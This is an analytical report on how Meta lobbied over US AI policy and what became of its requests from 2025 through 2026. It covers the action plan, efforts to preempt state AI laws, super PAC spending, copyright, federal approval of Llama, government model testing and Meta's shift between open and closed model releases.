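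CAISI was also to examine Chinese models for censorship, Communist Party talking points and hidden backdoors. An official finding that DeepSeek's models are unsafe could help Meta promote Llama. Another provision limits government purchases of language models to those whose developers keep them "free from top-down ideological bias", a new condition Meta must meet to win government customers.

The plan also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past orders, aimed at changing any that "unduly burden AI innovation". This may benefit Meta, which is under one of the commission's privacy orders, although the plan doesn't name any company.

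### Kaplan's reaction

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, praised the plan on *Fox & Friends* the next morning. Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares* quotes him calling it "incredibly important" for jobs and national security. Kaplan said China's government was removing obstacles for its AI companies and building huge amounts of energy capacity for their data centres, and that America had to win for global standards to reflect American values.

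None of the quoted remarks concerns open models, copyright or state laws. Kaplan had good reason to be pleased with the plan, but he also had reason to be polite about it, because Trump had just praised Meta by name in his speech, along with OpenAI, Google and Nvidia (Michigan Public, 2025). Kaplan's praise on television is therefore poor evidence of how Meta judged the result, and no evidence of whether Meta had brought it about.

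### Did Meta influence the plan?

Many others besides Meta asked the government to support open models. In comments filed on 28 February, IBM (2025) asked it to "focus on hardware, not AI model weights" in its export controls. That request matches the final plan more closely than anything known from Meta's submission. Hugging Face (2025), which runs the main website for sharing AI models, asked the government to expand NAIRR, and the plan also recommends this.

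The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, asked for NAIRR, government use of open models and no export controls on those models. Meta and IBM founded the Alliance, so its requests were not independent of Meta's. Meta also belonged to AI Progress (2025), a coalition with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI that filed separate comments on copyright. Meta could therefore have reached the drafters through these groups as well as through its own submission.

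Similar wording is weak evidence that the plan drew on Meta's submission. The plan's point about sensitive data resembles Meta's, but the Institute for Progress also wrote that users can adapt an open model without showing confidential data to its developer, and anyone who favours open models is likely to mention this.

The policy of not restricting open weights also predated the plan. IBM cited the NTIA's July 2024 report, which had advised the Biden administration against restricting them for the time being. Meta had lobbied for that advice and may have had some influence then, but by 2025 it was asking the White House to keep an existing policy. Trump's officials had also made clear that they disliked AI regulation before they read any comments. In March, Newton predicted in Platformer that the technology companies would get much of what they wanted.

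There is some evidence, however, that officials disagreed about open models, in which case outside arguments could have tipped the balance. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for them unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from America's shared knowledge. But VentureBeat's *Why open source AI became an American national priority*, which also reported surprise, points to competition with China and to DeepSeek, whose success officials could see for themselves.

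The best evidence of Meta's influence would be drafts of the plan from before and after officials read its submission, or emails and testimony about why they changed a passage. Records of meetings would also help, since not all the lobbying went through the public comments. The Association of American Publishers, for example, said it had dealt with the administration while officials were drafting the plan. Without such records, one can look for cases where Meta asked for something unusual, or where officials previously held a different view.

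Meta, OpenAI and Google all wanted a declaration on fair use, which made it a reasonable test of the companies' power, and they got nothing in writing. Meta also didn't get a preference for open models in government, which would have put its closed competitors at a disadvantage. It did best where the White House already agreed with it or where most of the industry wanted the same thing.

The most promising lead on Meta's influence concerns water permits. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit and simpler procedures under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act. The plan tells officials to explore a nationwide Section 404 permit for data centres, and specifies that builders should not have to notify the government before construction. That is detailed enough to have come from a submission. A search of the other 10,067 comments would show whether only Meta suggested it. If several companies did,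 the match is weak evidence that Meta influenced the plan.

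## What happened to each request from August 2025 to December 2026

### State AI laws

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again trying to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They failed, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order against such laws. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on the list could lose part of their federal broadband funding.

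The order went further than the action plan, which had only recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding grants. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had not passed a general AI statute. Lawsuits could only help Meta slowly, one state at a time.

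The White House also pressed state legislators directly, telling Republican leaders in Utah in February 2026 that it opposed a bill requiring AI developers to publish safety plans. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after Trump's order, states were increasingly passing AI rules anyway.

In March 2026 the White House told Congress what it wanted in a preemption law. Under its *National Policy Framework* (2026), states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own use of AI. They would not be allowed to regulate AI development or "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

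That last rule would help Meta more than most of its rivals, because Meta can't cut off someone who uses a downloaded copy of Llama to break the law. Under a law like California's vetoed SB 1047, Meta could be liable for harm it couldn't stop. But Google had also asked for similar protection in 2025, so the rule isn't a sign of Meta's influence in particular.

Congress produced several competing proposals. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported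 that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while other groups objected to any limit on the states.

The White House was negotiating a different deal with Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. Axios' *Scoop* described a package that would override some state AI laws and also include age verification, protection against AI copies of people's voices and faces, and the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act. That act would require social media platforms to take reasonable care to protect children. Meta, which owns Instagram, would get relief from some state AI laws in exchange for new duties in its main business.

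A third draft was even riskier for an open-weight developer. In September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would override state AI laws but let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge a decision in court. The bill would apply only to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. Meta might therefore be exempt until its models caught up.

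Congress had enacted neither these proposals nor any other preemption law by December 2026. The 2025 moratorium would have restrained the states without imposing comparable safety duties on AI developers, but by summer 2026 each of the main proposals included obligations for technology companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in September, with Trump still opposed to regulation. The Congress elected in November is more inclined toward strict rules, but these would have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono sees an opening for a light federal law, but deadlock seems at least as likely and would leave the state laws in force.

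### Meta's election spending

Beyond its efforts in Washington, Meta committed $65 million to four super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. The American Technology Excellence Project received $45 million, and a group focused on California received $20 million. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the money. The committees supported candidates of both parties in the primaries, particularly in states that were considering AI laws or a halt to new data centres. In California, Meta's group spent about $1.2 million on Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

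Accounts of Meta's 2025 submission don't make clear what remedy the company wanted for differing state laws. Its political spending suggests that it was prepared to fight those laws in state legislatures, and to back Democrats if necessary.

The two groups then refunded $25 million to Meta in July and August 2026, which left about $40 million. A spokesperson called the refunds part of "adjustments" and would not explain further.

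Other AI money achieved little that year. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wanted a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It spent more than $8.1 million in a New York primary against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the most the network spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for a Republican in South Carolina who also lost. These results suggest that defeating one legislator is easier than making AI regulation unpopular, but they are weak evidence about Meta's own candidates, and Meta's refunds came before the November vote.

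Meta's request for faster data centre permits met the same public opposition. In March, the White House asked Congress to streamline federal permitting but left zoning to the states, so a town could still block a data centre that had its federal wetlands permit. In November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

### Fair use

The action plan had avoided copyright, but the March 2026 recommendations addressed it. The White House said it believed that training AI on copyrighted material is lawful, but it acknowledged "arguments to the contrary" and said the courts should decide. It also told Congress to do nothing that would affect the courts' decision.

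Meta wanted an executive order declaring such training fair use, which could at least have led government lawyers to support Meta in court. The March document does not instruct them to do so. Meta's lawyers can quote it, but a judge has little reason to defer to a belief stated without any legal argument.

The advice that Congress stay out is equally a reason to oppose a bill that would make AI companies pay for training data and one that would declare training lawful. Meta had won its first case, so it could tolerate leaving the matter to the courts, but this gave it far less certainty than it had requested.

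One recommendation could even weaken Meta's position. The White House suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group without risking an antitrust suit. The law would leave open whether companies need a licence. But if thousands of authors and publishers could sell licences through a single organisation, AI companies would find it harder to argue that they can't negotiate with everyone whose work they use.

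A company that used pirated books may gain little from a favourable ruling on training, as Anthropic found. Two days before the Kadrey decision, William Alsup, another judge in the same federal court, held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books.

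A settlement sets no precedent, and Alsup's reasoning doesn't bind the judge in Meta's case. But Meta had also downloaded pirated books, and the Kadrey ruling left open the claim that Meta had distributed copies of them. Even a declaration that training is fair use might not have covered that claim.

Meta was still asking for help with training data in August 2026, seventeen months after the submission. In an essay that month, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that American laboratories face "many additional restrictions on training data" and wrote that US policy must reduce them (quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap*). He still presented the issue as one of competition with foreign laboratories.

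### Llama in the federal government

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, approved Llama for federal agencies on 22 September 2025. It had checked that the models met federal requirements, so each agency would have less to check for itself. The agencies pay Meta nothing, because the models are free to download, and they keep control of where they store and process their data, an advantage Meta had emphasized in its submission.

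Meta had asked for a preference, however, and the GSA gave only approval. It treated Llama as one option among several, much as the action plan had suggested with its procurement "toolbox". The GSA had already arranged for agencies to get OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for a dollar and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. At those prices, a free model saves an agency almost nothing, particularly since an agency that runs Llama itself has to pay for the computers.

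The approval also applied to Llama, a family of models that Meta soon stopped prioritizing. Agencies can keep the copies of Llama they have, but they could not download Meta's next flagship model, introduced in April 2026.

### Muse Spark and the government's model reviews

Zuckerberg had hinted at the change a week after the action plan came out, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. The new flagship, Muse Spark, was Meta's first reasoning model, and Meta kept its weights private. At first, outside developers could use it only if Meta selected them for a private preview. Fortune (2026) considered this more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

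Meta kept its best model closed, although no export control required it to. This was consistent with its request, which was for the freedom to choose whether to release models openly. But the decision weakened Meta's warning that without American open models, the world would build on Chinese ones.

Officials now wanted to see such models before release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before any trusted partner received them.

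Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to government reviews of its AI, according to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Officials had been pressing the company by email. Spokesperson Francis Brennan replied that Meta shared the aim of "robust and secure frontier AI" and expected to sign the agreement soon. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, also reported that Meta expected to sign.

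It is unclear whether Meta signed a testing agreement. In September Zuckerberg joined other technology leaders in signing Trump's "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary pact on safeguards that relies on companies to police themselves. That is a different commitment from giving government testers a model before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House completed its testing framework in August without publishing it, so it's hard to say what a review would involve.

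Also in June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic switched them off worldwide because it found the order impractical to follow. The action plan had not promised to exempt American models from such controls. Officials could only restrict an open model this way before its release, so Meta had particular reason to worry about how they would use the reviews.

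### The open-weights letter and Chinese models

In 2025, Meta feared that the government would block exports of American models. By July 2026, officials were also considering whether to keep Chinese models out of the country, after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had come close to the leading American models.

On 24 July, 25 organisations published a letter against restrictions on open models. The August version of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250 signatories, including Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The letter is more candid about risk than Meta's reported arguments of 2025. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also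 fail or leak.

So many companies could sign the letter partly because its demands are so limited. It opposes "premature restrictions on open models" but does not define "premature". Companies that want strict controls on future models with dangerous abilities can accept that wording, as can companies that want none. Days after the first version appeared, The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* (2026) still described OpenAI and Anthropic as advocates of tighter controls on the most capable systems.

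Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that month that banning advanced Chinese models was "not an effective solution". He thought the United States should find out where it was behind and remove the obstacles. He also criticised companies that wanted to restrict frontier models, because he thought this would concentrate power in too few hands.

This is one position that doesn't obviously serve Meta, since a ban on Chinese models would remove its strongest open competitors from the American market. But to enforce a ban, Washington would need legal powers over freely downloadable weights, and a later administration could use those powers against Meta. Zuckerberg may have taken the position on principle, to avoid setting that precedent, or both.

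### Glimmer and Meta's business interest

On 10 August Meta returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. It trained them by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, here Muse Spark. Zuckerberg published his essay "The Future is for Everyone" the same day. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model, "in the coming weeks".

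Critics saw a commercial motive in the announcement. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated it as a fresh start for a struggling AI business. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, reassure investors, and gain a political argument for government support. Zuckerberg answered that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the industry had always moved towards openness.

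The timing supports critics who doubt Meta's sincerity. Meta opened its models while rivals earned more from selling access, closed its flagship when it hoped to catch up with them, and promised to open it again once it had fallen short. The case against controlling models like Llama doesn't depend on Meta's sincerity. Meta's record matters more for its claim that America can rely on it to supply an alternative to Chinese models. It is unclear whether Meta ever released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Its developer site now presents a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3, as a model that developers use through Meta's own service.
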